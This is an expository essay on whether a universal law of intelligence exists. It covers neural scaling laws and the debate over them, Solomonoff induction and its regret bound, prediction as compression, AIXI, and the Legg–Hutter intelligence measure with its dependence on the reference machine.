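# Is There a Universal Law of Intelligence? Optimal Learners, Scaling Laws and the Single-Quantity Question

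## What a universal law of intelligence could mean

A universal law of intelligence would be one rule that governs how well any system learns and acts, be it a person, an ant or a computer program. No such law is generally accepted, though people have looked for one for over a century. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he attributed this to a single general ability. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out a mathematical theory of the best possible predictor. The newest candidate comes from the engineering of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, or parameters. Since about 2017, researchers have found that these networks improve along smooth curves as their builders supply more data and more computing power ("compute" for short).

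Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, based a claim about intelligence in general on those curves. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had brought superintelligence within reach. He wrote that humanity had discovered "an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*). A distribution is the pattern of how likely different data are, and Altman added that the algorithm also learns the rules behind the pattern. He wrote that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more compute and data make the algorithm better at helping people solve hard problems. In 2025 he gave a formula in which intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis*, describes a more radical view, that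 intelligence is nothing more than simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at enormous scale.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks Altman has mistaken a trend for a law. In a talk at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he complained that Altman treats scaling laws (the formulas that engineers fit to these curves) "like they're a property of the universe". Marcus considers them observations, like Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years until the pace slowed. He had already made the comparison in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), where he also raised an objection at least as important, that the curves measure how well a network predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. Marcus (2025), in *The most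 underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, as also saying in late 2024 that "these are not physical laws".

### Learners, losses and priors

A learner is anything that uses observations to make predictions or choose actions. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how a neural network learns. The network starts with random parameters and predicts the answer to each example in its training data. A formula called the loss measures how bad each prediction was, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and the process repeats. A language model, for example, predicts which words are most likely to come after "the cat jumped on the". The builders then score the finished network on test data, which they kept out of training, because a network that had only memorised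 its training examples would do well on those and badly on anything else.

The usual score for such guesses is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 50 percent chance has a loss of 1 bit. The loss is 0.15 bits for a forecast of 90 percent, 3.3 bits for 10 percent, and infinite for 0 percent.

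Data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose ten days have gone dry, wet, dry, wet and so on, and a learner considers only two hypotheses: that dry and wet days strictly alternate, starting with a dry one, or that each day is a fair coin toss. The record has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1 in 1,024 under the second. The learner's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. If it starts with equal weights, it will predict a dry eleventh day with 99.95 percent confidence. If it starts by treating the coin toss as a thousand times more plausible, its confidence will be only 75 percent. Inductive bias is a wider term for whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions to others that fit the data equally well. A neural network keeps no explicit list of hypotheses, so its inductive bias comes from its architecture (how its parameters are connected)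 and its training method.

One old answer to where a prior should come from is to favour simple hypotheses. One way to measure simplicity, taken from computer science, is to write each hypothesis as a program that generates the data and count the program's symbols. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can print "01" half a million times, but a million digits from coin tosses will almost surely have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The count depends on the programming language, because a language could have a one-letter command that prints some particular long string of digits. Theorists therefore fix one language in advance, called the reference machine.

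A benchmark is a more practical measure. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics problems scored by the number of right answers. Much of the argument over scaling is about whether lower loss leads to higher benchmark scores, and whether either amounts to intelligence.

### Four claims under one name

Talk of a universal law tends to run four claims together.

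- The optimum claim: there is a best possible learner against which we can judge all others. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, put "Universal AI", his theory of such an agent, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.
- The regularity claim: the performance of learning systems follows one quantitative rule as resources grow. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that within a family of architectures the test loss follows a power law in compute, data and network size, which means that each tenfold increase shrinks the loss by the same factor.
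- The convergence claim: different successful learners arrive at the same solution or the same internal representations. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce near-identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.
- The single-quantity claim: one number can tell us how intelligent a system is. IQ is the familiar example for people, and the Legg–Hutter score is a formal one meant for any agent whatever.

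Altman's few lines rely on several of these claims. He makes the regularity claim when he says that more resources bring better results, and do so precisely. He refers to "hard problems" without saying which ones, which assumes something close to the single-quantity claim. An algorithm that can learn any distribution is not necessarily the best learner. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that a method as crude as looking up the most similar past cases will, with suitable settings and unlimited data, get as close as you like to the lowest error any method could reach. But when the problem is hard, it needs impractically large amounts of data.

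None of the four claims entails another. Chess, for example, has a perfect strategy because the game is finite, but human players may never come near it. The existence of that strategy doesn't imply a rule for how playing strength grows with hardware. It also doesn't mean that strong players will choose the same move, since many positions have several equally good ones. Nor does it guarantee a single ranking of imperfect players, because Anna may reliably beat Ben, Ben beat Carla, and Carla beat Anna. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) likewise grant that different intelligent systems might be optimal under different limits on their resources.

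Performance can improve regularly on many tasks without a common ability causing the improvement. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 for early scaling laws in vision, language and audio, which means that ten times the resources cut the loss by about 15 to 55 percent. Each task can have its own regular curve, and any of those curves could level off well above the lowest possible loss.

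Convergence might only mean that learners learned from the same data and so make the same mistakes. Two networks trained on the same photographs may both learn to recognise cows by the grass. Simon and colleagues also warn that the amount of convergence researchers find depends heavily on how they measure similarity. As for the single-quantity claim, a number that summarised everybody's test scores would not imply that there is a highest possible score, a formula for raising scores, or a single method by which people earn them.

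The claims support each other if we add further premises. If there were exactly one optimum, and every learner came closer to it with scale, then learners would converge. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about these two premises. Oldenburg and colleagues describe "intelligence realists", who hold that one universal process makes up all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Realists interpret the scaling curves as movement toward that process, while pluralists interpret them as networks getting better at particular benchmarks. Both camps expect the curves to fall, so the fall alone doesn't show which is right.

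### What a law would have to do

Calling scaling laws "empirical", as Marcus does, doesn't settle whether they are laws. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others found their laws as regularities before anyone had deeper explanations for them. Such laws can also have limits. Hooke's law fails if you stretch a spring too far, and engineers learn that limit along with the law. The comparison with Moore's law is also loose in one respect, because Moore's law ties progress to the calendar, while a scaling law ties loss to resources, whatever the year. Moore's law held only while chip makers kept paying for the next factory. If everyone stopped building larger networks, a trend like Moore's would end, but stopping wouldn't affect whether the scaling law is true.

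Marcus has a stronger point when he asks how widely the curves apply. A universal law should hold across architectures, kinds of data and species. Scaling laws partly meet this standard, since curves of the same shape appear for text, images and sound. But the constants differ, and Simon and colleagues know of no framework that can reliably predict the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture. Having to measure these values doesn't by itself disqualify scaling laws, because Ohm's law also depends on a resistance that has to be measured for each wire.

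Comparing species is harder. The desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method suits featureless sand but, as Oldenburg and colleagues note, would fail badly in a forest. A realist will answer that ants and people both approximate the best way to plan a path under uncertainty, while a pluralist will deny that they face the same problem. Anyone who wants a law to cover both needs a quantity that can be measured in ants and in people, and defended without assuming that either side is right.

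A law should also predict cases outside the data used to fit it. Scaling laws have a good record here, within a range. Engineers fit a curve to small networks and use it to choose the size of a large network and the amount of training data before they pay to train it. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive when extrapolated a limited distance, but note cases in which the simple versions break down.

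The law should also be falsifiable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that test loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. A curve that flattened out would refute the weak hypothesis. They argue that nothing could refute the strong one, because it doesn't specify which ability will appear or when. Some of the suddenness may also come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right half the time, and a larger model gets each digit right 90 percent of the time. If the benchmark gives credit only when all five digits of the answer are right, the score rises from 3 percent to 59 percent.

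Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, since people care about loss only for the sake of abilities. That seems a little harsh, but it does point to a gap between scaling laws and a law of intelligence. Closing that gap requires a second rule that predicts ability from loss and is as open to refutation as the scaling laws are.

Marcus, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, complains that the public claim about scaling has become less precise. "Scaling" once meant forecasting a model's performance almost exactly from its data and compute, he writes, and now it means expecting some improvement of unknown size. The complaint is fair, but his own evidence is just as imprecise. In the Royal Society talk he cited Meta's Llama 4, which "fell off the curve", and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was "just okay". These are judgments about products, not measurements of loss against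 compute. His 2022 suggestion that deep learning was nearing a wall has also held up poorly. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats of AI systems that include producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These feats don't show that larger training runs alone were responsible, and they don't help settle whether scaling is a law.

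### The ideal engine

A scaling law describes what learners do, while the optimum claim sets a standard for them. Heat engines show how the two can fit together. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine whose efficiency depends only on two temperatures. It equals one minus the cold temperature divided by the hot one, both on the absolute scale. With steam at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, even a perfect engine turns only half of the heat into work. A real engine running at 30 percent efficiency between those temperatures is consistent with Carnot's limit, but one running at 60 percent would contradict the laws of thermodynamics.

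Prediction has the same kind of limit. No method can forecast the tosses of a fair coin with an average log loss below 1 bit per toss in the long run. Solomonoff's ideal predictor and Hutter's AIXI correspond to the perfect engine. Chatbots that predict far worse than the ideal, however many there are, don't refute the claim that it is optimal. The ideal describes real systems only if we also assume that they approach it as they grow, and that assumption could be false.

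Like Simon and colleagues, the writer Kevin Kelly draws hope from the history of steam in *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), because working engines came before thermodynamics. Kelly recalls that engineers spent decades on wasteful machines before they understood that power comes from a difference in temperature. With a theory of intelligence, he thinks, we could work out whether today's language models achieve 1 percent or 90 percent of what their hardware allows. He grants that there may be no such theory, and that intelligence may be as messy as life.

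The comparison with steam is weakest in measurement. Two temperature readings are enough to calculate Carnot's limit for any engine. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's ideal prediction exactly, and the ideal depends on the choice of reference machine, so nobody can directly measure how far a model is from it.

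## Solomonoff induction as the best possible predictor

Solomonoff's ideal predictor is a weighted average of other predictors. The learner in the weather example, which weighed strict alternation against coin tosses, was a small average of this kind. Solomonoff's average includes every program a computer can run, and shorter programs get more weight. A short piece of algebra shows that no single program can do much better than the average over a long run of data.

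### The mixture bound

Suppose we have a list of predictors, each of which gives probabilities for the next symbol, whatever came before. If we multiply together the probabilities that predictor i gave to each symbol of a string x as it came, we get its probability for the whole string, Qᵢ(x). We then give each predictor a prior weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and define the mixture P as

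P(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + w₃Q₃(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and P(x) ≥ wᵢQᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the inequality round and makes it a statement about log loss:

loss of P on x ≤ loss of Qᵢ on x + log(1/wᵢ)

A learner's regret is its extra loss compared with a given competitor on the same data. The mixture's regret against any member is therefore at most log(1/w), where w is that member's weight. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that this bound needs no assumption about where the data come from. It holds even if an adversary picks every symbol to hurt the mixture. The bound also doesn't grow with the amount of data. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them,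 whether the string has a thousand symbols or a trillion.

For example, a mixture might give "always 1" a weight of 1/4, "alternate 1 and 0" (starting with 1) a weight of 1/8, and a fair coin a weight of 1/4, leaving the remaining 3/8 unassigned. "Always 1" gives the string 1111 a probability of 1, alternation gives it 0, and the coin gives it 1/16, so the mixture's probability is 1/4 + 1/64, or 17/64. The same calculation for 11111 gives 33/128. After 1111, the mixture's probability that the next symbol is another 1 is the second figure divided by the first, which is 33/34, or about 0.97.

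| Seen so far | Probability of a 1 next | Total loss if a 1 comes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1.68 bits |
| 11 | 9/10 | 1.83 bits |
| 111 | 17/18 | 1.91 bits |
| 1111 | 33/34 | 1.96 bits |

"Always 1" has no loss on 1111, so the mixture's regret against it is 1.91 bits, just under the limit of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Most of that loss came from the first two symbols. If the fifth symbol is 0, "always 1" has an infinite loss and only the coin is left in the mixture. On 11110 the mixture has lost 7 bits and the coin 5, so the regret against the coin is exactly 2 bits, the bound's limit.

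### Every program at once

A mixture predicts well only if at least one of its members does, which is a reason to include as many as possible. Solomonoff proposed including everything computable. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the idea to the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could take the form "given a machine and a desired output, find the input". Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence did not fit that form. McCarthy then wondered whether, if you found a machine that printed the sequence so far, whatever it printed next would be a reasonable continuation. They got no further, which left open which machine to choose, since many different machines will print the same opening.

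In a 1960 technical report, Solomonoff proposed a way to weigh the machines against each other. A sequence would get a probability of 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest program had n binary digits. The proposal had technical faults. The 2ⁿ strings of n digits have a total weight of 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite. Probabilities could also only be powers of two, which rules out 33/34, for example. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four versions of the theory, and acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who was working on randomness, independently arrived at the same measure of complexity in 1963 and 1964.

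The form in use today comes from Leonid Levin, who published it in 1970 in *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, a survey he wrote with Alexander Zvonkin. He took it further in his 1971 dissertation, available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach* (2010). Picture a computer that reads its program one binary digit at a time and prints its output one symbol at a time, without ever erasing anything. Toss a fair coin for each digit of the program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of n digits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

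M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

where each program ends at the digit the computer had reached when it finished printing x, so that none counts twice. To predict, divide: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). As Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, put it, the likely strings are "those with many short explanations".

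Some of these programs print a fixed string, but others use their first digits as instructions and the rest as random numbers, so they can imitate a coin, a loaded die or a forecaster with any computable rule. Levin proved that M is a mixture over all of them. A predictor with an n-digit program has a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so by the mixture bound, M's regret against it is at most about n bits. Some random programs never print another symbol, so M's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, like the weights in the example with 3/8 in reserve. Solomonoff disliked this and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

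Solomonoff's predictor, M, is the best possible in the sense that no program's lead over it can grow without limit, but the limit can be too large to be useful. A one-megabyte forecasting program is 8 million bits long, so the bound allows M to lose up to 8 million bits more than that program. On a million binary digits of data, this guarantees nothing useful, because fifty-fifty guessing loses only a million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues, who include Hutter and argue for the theory, accept that the constants become large when the competitor is a specialised method with background information built in.

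Calling M "the" best predictor is also an exaggeration. Ebtekar and colleagues mention several other constructions that match every computable predictor up to a constant. M also depends on the choice of reference machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) counts this dependence among the theory's well-known problems.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) also call the mixture optimal in a second sense, because any predictor that does better in one environment must do worse in another. This does little to single out Solomonoff's predictor, since a predictor that always says 1 has the same property. Any rival that says something else at some point will do worse on the sequence that continues with 1s from there. The argument that Solomonoff's predictor is optimal therefore depends on the regret bound.

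### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a theorem that compares M with the true probabilities, whereas regret compares one predictor with another. Suppose the data come from a computable source, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities for the next symbol, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. The error at each step is the difference between the probability M gives to a 1 and the true probability. Solomonoff showed that the expected sum of the squared errors is finite, even over an endless sequence, and is at most a constant times K. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) gives the bound for the rescaled version of M as about 0.35K, which is half of K times the natural logarithm of 2.

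The theorem follows from the mixture bound. The source is a computable predictor, so M's total expected regret against it is at most about K bits. Each forecast that differs from the true probability adds at least twice the square of the difference to this expected regret (in natural-log units). The total expected squared error is therefore bounded too.

If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the squared error, so on average there can be at most about 3,500 such forecasts over an infinite sequence. Gács and Vitányi illustrate how wide the class of sources is with a sequence in which every second digit comes from the binary expansion of π and the others come from coin tosses. M's predictions will approach certainty on the digits of π and a probability of one half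 on the tosses, even though M is not given the information that π is involved or which digits are random.

The result extends from probabilities to decisions. Rathmanner and Hutter consider any penalty between 0 and 1 per decision, and compare someone who acts on the mixture with someone who knows the true source. The square roots of their total expected penalties differ by at most the square root of 2 ln(1/w), where w is the source's weight. This bound is about 12 for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For that weight, if the person who knows the source has a total expected penalty of one million, the person who acts on the mixture has at most 2.4 percent more.

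None of this guarantees that any single prediction will be accurate. A fair coin lands 1111 one time in sixteen, and the three-member mixture then gives the next 1 a probability of 0.97 when the true probability is 0.5. The theorem therefore bounds expected error. A change of subject can also produce bad forecasts after a long run of good ones. Solomonoff imagines asking the system about algebra until it makes very few errors, and then switching to linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer program than one that can answer only algebra questions, so K and the permitted error are both larger.

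Solomonoff concluded that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols so far. Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected error declines smoothly. This condition is needed because a finite total still allows occasional large errors arbitrarily late. For example, if a source prints a billion 1s and then only 0s, M will give almost no probability to the first 0, even though the source's program is barely longer than the one for printing 1s for ever.

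The theorem also does not cover sources that no program can simulate. The mixture bound still applies, since it holds for any data, but it guarantees only that M will do nearly as well as the best computable predictor, which may itself do badly. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the restriction as mild. Every scientific model, they argue, consists of precise rules that a computer could follow, provided it can also use random numbers to cover quantum mechanics. But this argument is about our models, and it is a further assumption that the world is like them.

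The guarantee also doesn't fully carry over to a predictor that is only close to the ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a predictor can be nearly ideal on average and still fail badly on some sources. Suppose a predictor matches the mixture except after one opening string, to which the mixture gives a one-in-a-million chance. After that string, it replaces the next thousand forecasts with fifty-fifty guesses. Its average log loss over data drawn from the mixture rises by at most a thousandth of a bit, but for a source that always begins with that string, all thousand forecasts are useless. The average weights sources by their prior weights, so when it rises this little, only rare sources can have large added losses.

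### Prediction as compression

A code turns each message into a string of binary digits, called a codeword. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends if no codeword is the beginning of another. A codeword of L digits then rules out all longer strings that begin with it, which make up a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the strings of any given longer length, so these fractions can't add up to more than 1 across all codewords. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1 either, so any set of probabilities yields a code in which a message of probability p gets log₂(1/p) digits, rounded up. A forecaster who gives sun a probability of 1/2, cloud 1/4, and rain and snow 1/8 each can encode the four forecasts as 0, 10, 110 and 111. If the probabilities are right, the average report takes 1.75 digits, compared with 2 if all four codewords had the same length.

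Log₂(1/p) is also the log loss, so a predictor's total loss on a string is the length of the compressed string, up to rounding, and its regret is the number of extra digits. The three-member mixture has a loss of 1.91 bits on 1111, so it can encode the string in 2 digits instead of 4. It also needs only 2 digits for a million 1s, because it never assigns a run of 1s a probability below 1/4. The sender and receiver must agree on the string's length beforehand, and the receiver decodes the message with a copy of the same predictor.

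Conversely, any compression program can be used to make predictions. To predict the next bit of a file, we compress the file once with a 0 added to the end and once with a 1. If the version ending in 0 comes out three bits longer, we treat 1 as eight times as likely as 0.

The mixture bound also applies to compression. One way to send a string is to name a predictor, which takes log(1/w) digits, and then use that predictor's code. Under the bound, the mixture compresses the string at least as well as the best of these two-part messages. Statisticians who follow the minimum description length principle choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part message. Gács and Vitányi report that the principle's inventor, Jorma Rissanen, credited Solomonoff's work.

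With all programs in the mixture, the best two-part message is in effect the shortest program that prints the string. Gács and Vitányi relate that program's length to M's log loss. If the shortest program that prints a string (and perhaps more after it) has 1,000 digits, M's loss on the string is between about 980 and 1,000 bits. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a stronger result for almost all infinite sequences, for which the gap between program length and loss never exceeds a constant. So the ideal predictor is very nearly the ideal compressor, and training a language model to reduce its log loss amounts to training it to compress text.

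The equivalence holds for log loss but not for every way of scoring predictions. Two forecasters may both favour the right symbol every time, one with 51 percent confidence and the other with 99 percent. They make the same number of correct guesses, but encoding each symbol takes 0.97 binary digits with the first forecaster's predictions and 0.014 with the second's. A fair comparison must also count the length of the predictor's own program, since a decompressor containing *Hamlet* can reproduce the play from a single digit. Solomonoff's weights account for this by giving less weight to longer programs, including any that contain the play.

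## AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't affect the sequence it predicts. It sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, so it can learn from every mistake. Acting is harder, because an agent's actions affect both what it sees and what it can still achieve. It gets no evidence about a restaurant's food if it never eats there, and some mistakes, such as eating a poisonous mushroom, may be impossible to undo. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as the ideal agent for this problem. It combines Solomonoff's mixture with a search for the actions that bring the most reward.

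### From predicting to acting

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe acting as a loop in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, always guessing 2 wins 64 percent of the time, and a good agent will learn to switch to that guess.

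For AIXI, an environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. AIXI's mixture contains every such program, and a program of complexity K has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ. After each cycle, AIXI raises the weights of the programs that gave a high probability to what happened and lowers the rest.

To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead a fixed number of cycles, the horizon. Let V(h) be the highest total reward it can expect from now to the horizon after a history h of actions, observations and rewards. Then

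V(h) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(e | h, a) × [reward in e + V(hae)]

where the sum runs over every possible observation and reward e, P is the mixture's probability, hae is the history with a and e added, and V is 0 at the horizon. AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum. P depends on the whole history, so the calculation allows for what the agent will have learned by each later point.

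This means AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore. Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. The right one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns these possibilities weights of 1/4 and 3/4. With one pull to go, the left lever is better, since the right one gives only 0.25 on average. With ten pulls to go, staying on the left lever earns a total of 5. Trying the right lever once and then using whichever lever is better earns 10 with probability 1/4 and 4.5 with probability 3/4, an average of 5.875.

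### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its own prior, but another agent may do better in any particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have settled on "Yes", but in the thirteenth round the man will shoot anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

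A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture of environments, so it is optimal under its own prior by definition. Solomonoff's predictor has a stronger guarantee, because its regret against any computable competitor is bounded on any data. No guarantee that strong holds for actions. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter about deterministic policies, which never choose at random. For every such policy, including AIXI, there are computable environments in which it keeps falling short of the best achievable future reward by nearly a quarter, on a scale where the highest possible future reward is 1, no matter how long it has been learning.

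### One number for any agent

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that could apply to a fly, a person or a computer program. They started from ten definitions by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances. Walter Dearborn wrote of the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and David Wechsler wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Legg and Hutter found that all ten involved an individual who interacts with an environment, has a goal and can't fully anticipate the situations that arise. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

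They had picked the ten because the definitions took a similar view. Anne Anastasi, whom they discuss separately, called intelligence a composite of several functions and denied that it was a single ability. Legg and Hutter regard her definition as close to theirs, since she tied those functions to success within a culture. But their sentence doesn't settle whether one number can express the ability. The single-quantity claim enters only with the formula, which needs a rule for adding up performance in different environments:

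Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments where total reward never exceeds 1. The weights are the same as in AIXI's prior, so AIXI has the highest score by construction.

Reward represents the goal because a tester can't explain a task to a rat or to most machines, but can reward the right behaviour. The theory can also work without rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function, which assigns a value to each whole history. An optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events matter less and less the further in the future they are.

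Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer the simpler explanation, so the weights favour simple environments to make the score reward that preference on average. The same preference makes 10 the accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. Complexity here differs from difficulty, since an environment with intricate rules is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

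Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10. A generalist earns 0.6 in each, while a specialist earns 1 in the third and nothing in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.6 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.6 times the sum of the weights, or about 0.169, and the specialist scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation. The program would play terrible chess, but it would learn simple patterns in many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing.

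Another reference machine could have a short program for environment C and a long one for A, which would swap their complexities. The generalist would still score 0.169, because it earns the same reward in every environment, but the specialist would score 0.25 and rank higher. In prediction, changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to the total loss, which matters less as data accumulate. In the Legg–Hutter score, the change multiplies the environments' weights, and no later data correct them. Here, a difference of only 8 bits in program length multiplies one weight by 256.

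Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they had no proof. They also conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

### What a bad prior does

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem extends far beyond close rankings. Suppose the two-lever example changes so that, if the right lever is a dud, pulling it also stops the left lever from ever paying again. With N pulls remaining, trying the right lever now earns N/4 on average and staying on the left earns N/2, so the agent never tries the right lever, however large N is. The weights of the two hypotheses also stay at 1/4 and 3/4 forever, because both predict the same payments from the left lever.

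Leike and Hutter's proof works the same way for any computable policy. They put half of the prior on an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure. The ordinary mixture keeps a small weight of ε/2. The expected reward from departing is then at most ε/(1 + ε) on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than ε. So AIXI will follow the policy as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than ε. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The theory allows it because every computable environment still has some weight.

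The policy can be very poor. Suppose the task is to predict binary digits, with a reward for each correct guess, and the policy gets every third digit right. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy will also get only a third right, while random guessing would get about half. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is immune, since a threat about later rewards can't affect it.

They also built a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime has no reason to prefer any action. Suppose there are two actions and the agent lives for m cycles. On their reference machine, the first m digits of every program determine, cycle by cycle, whether the environment receives the agent's action or the opposite one. All patterns of digits have equal weight, so no action makes any outcome more likely, and every policy is optimal.

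These priors also undermine the score. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter also prove that if one policy beats another in some environment, it must do worse than the other in a different environment. This was once used to argue for AIXI, but it holds for every policy, just as it holds for the predictor that always predicts 1, so it doesn't favor AIXI.

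Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard. The conclusion carries some weight because Hutter proposed AIXI. It makes the claim that an optimum exists much weaker for acting than for predicting, since an agent is best only relative to a prior. The difference arises because a predictor with a bad prior soon gets evidence of its errors, while an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would reveal them. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but not, in general, the rewards of those it avoids.

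The natural defence is that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. This would still admit a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.001 whose favoured policy is to do nothing. That machine can run the standard machine's programs with only 10 extra bits, and translation in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is short. The proposal also requires a standard machine, and the choice of one is part of a wider dispute about where any learner's starting bias should come from.

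AIXI also comes to act optimally in a limited class of environments, where the next outcome depends only on the current state and action and the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided it looks further ahead over time. No mistake is permanent in such environments, which is a strong assumption to make about the real world.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Lattimore designed such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best achievable on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. To meet it, the agent has to take actions that it rates as very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. The agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because all policies perform equally well once none can earn a reward.

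### Replacing the search with prediction

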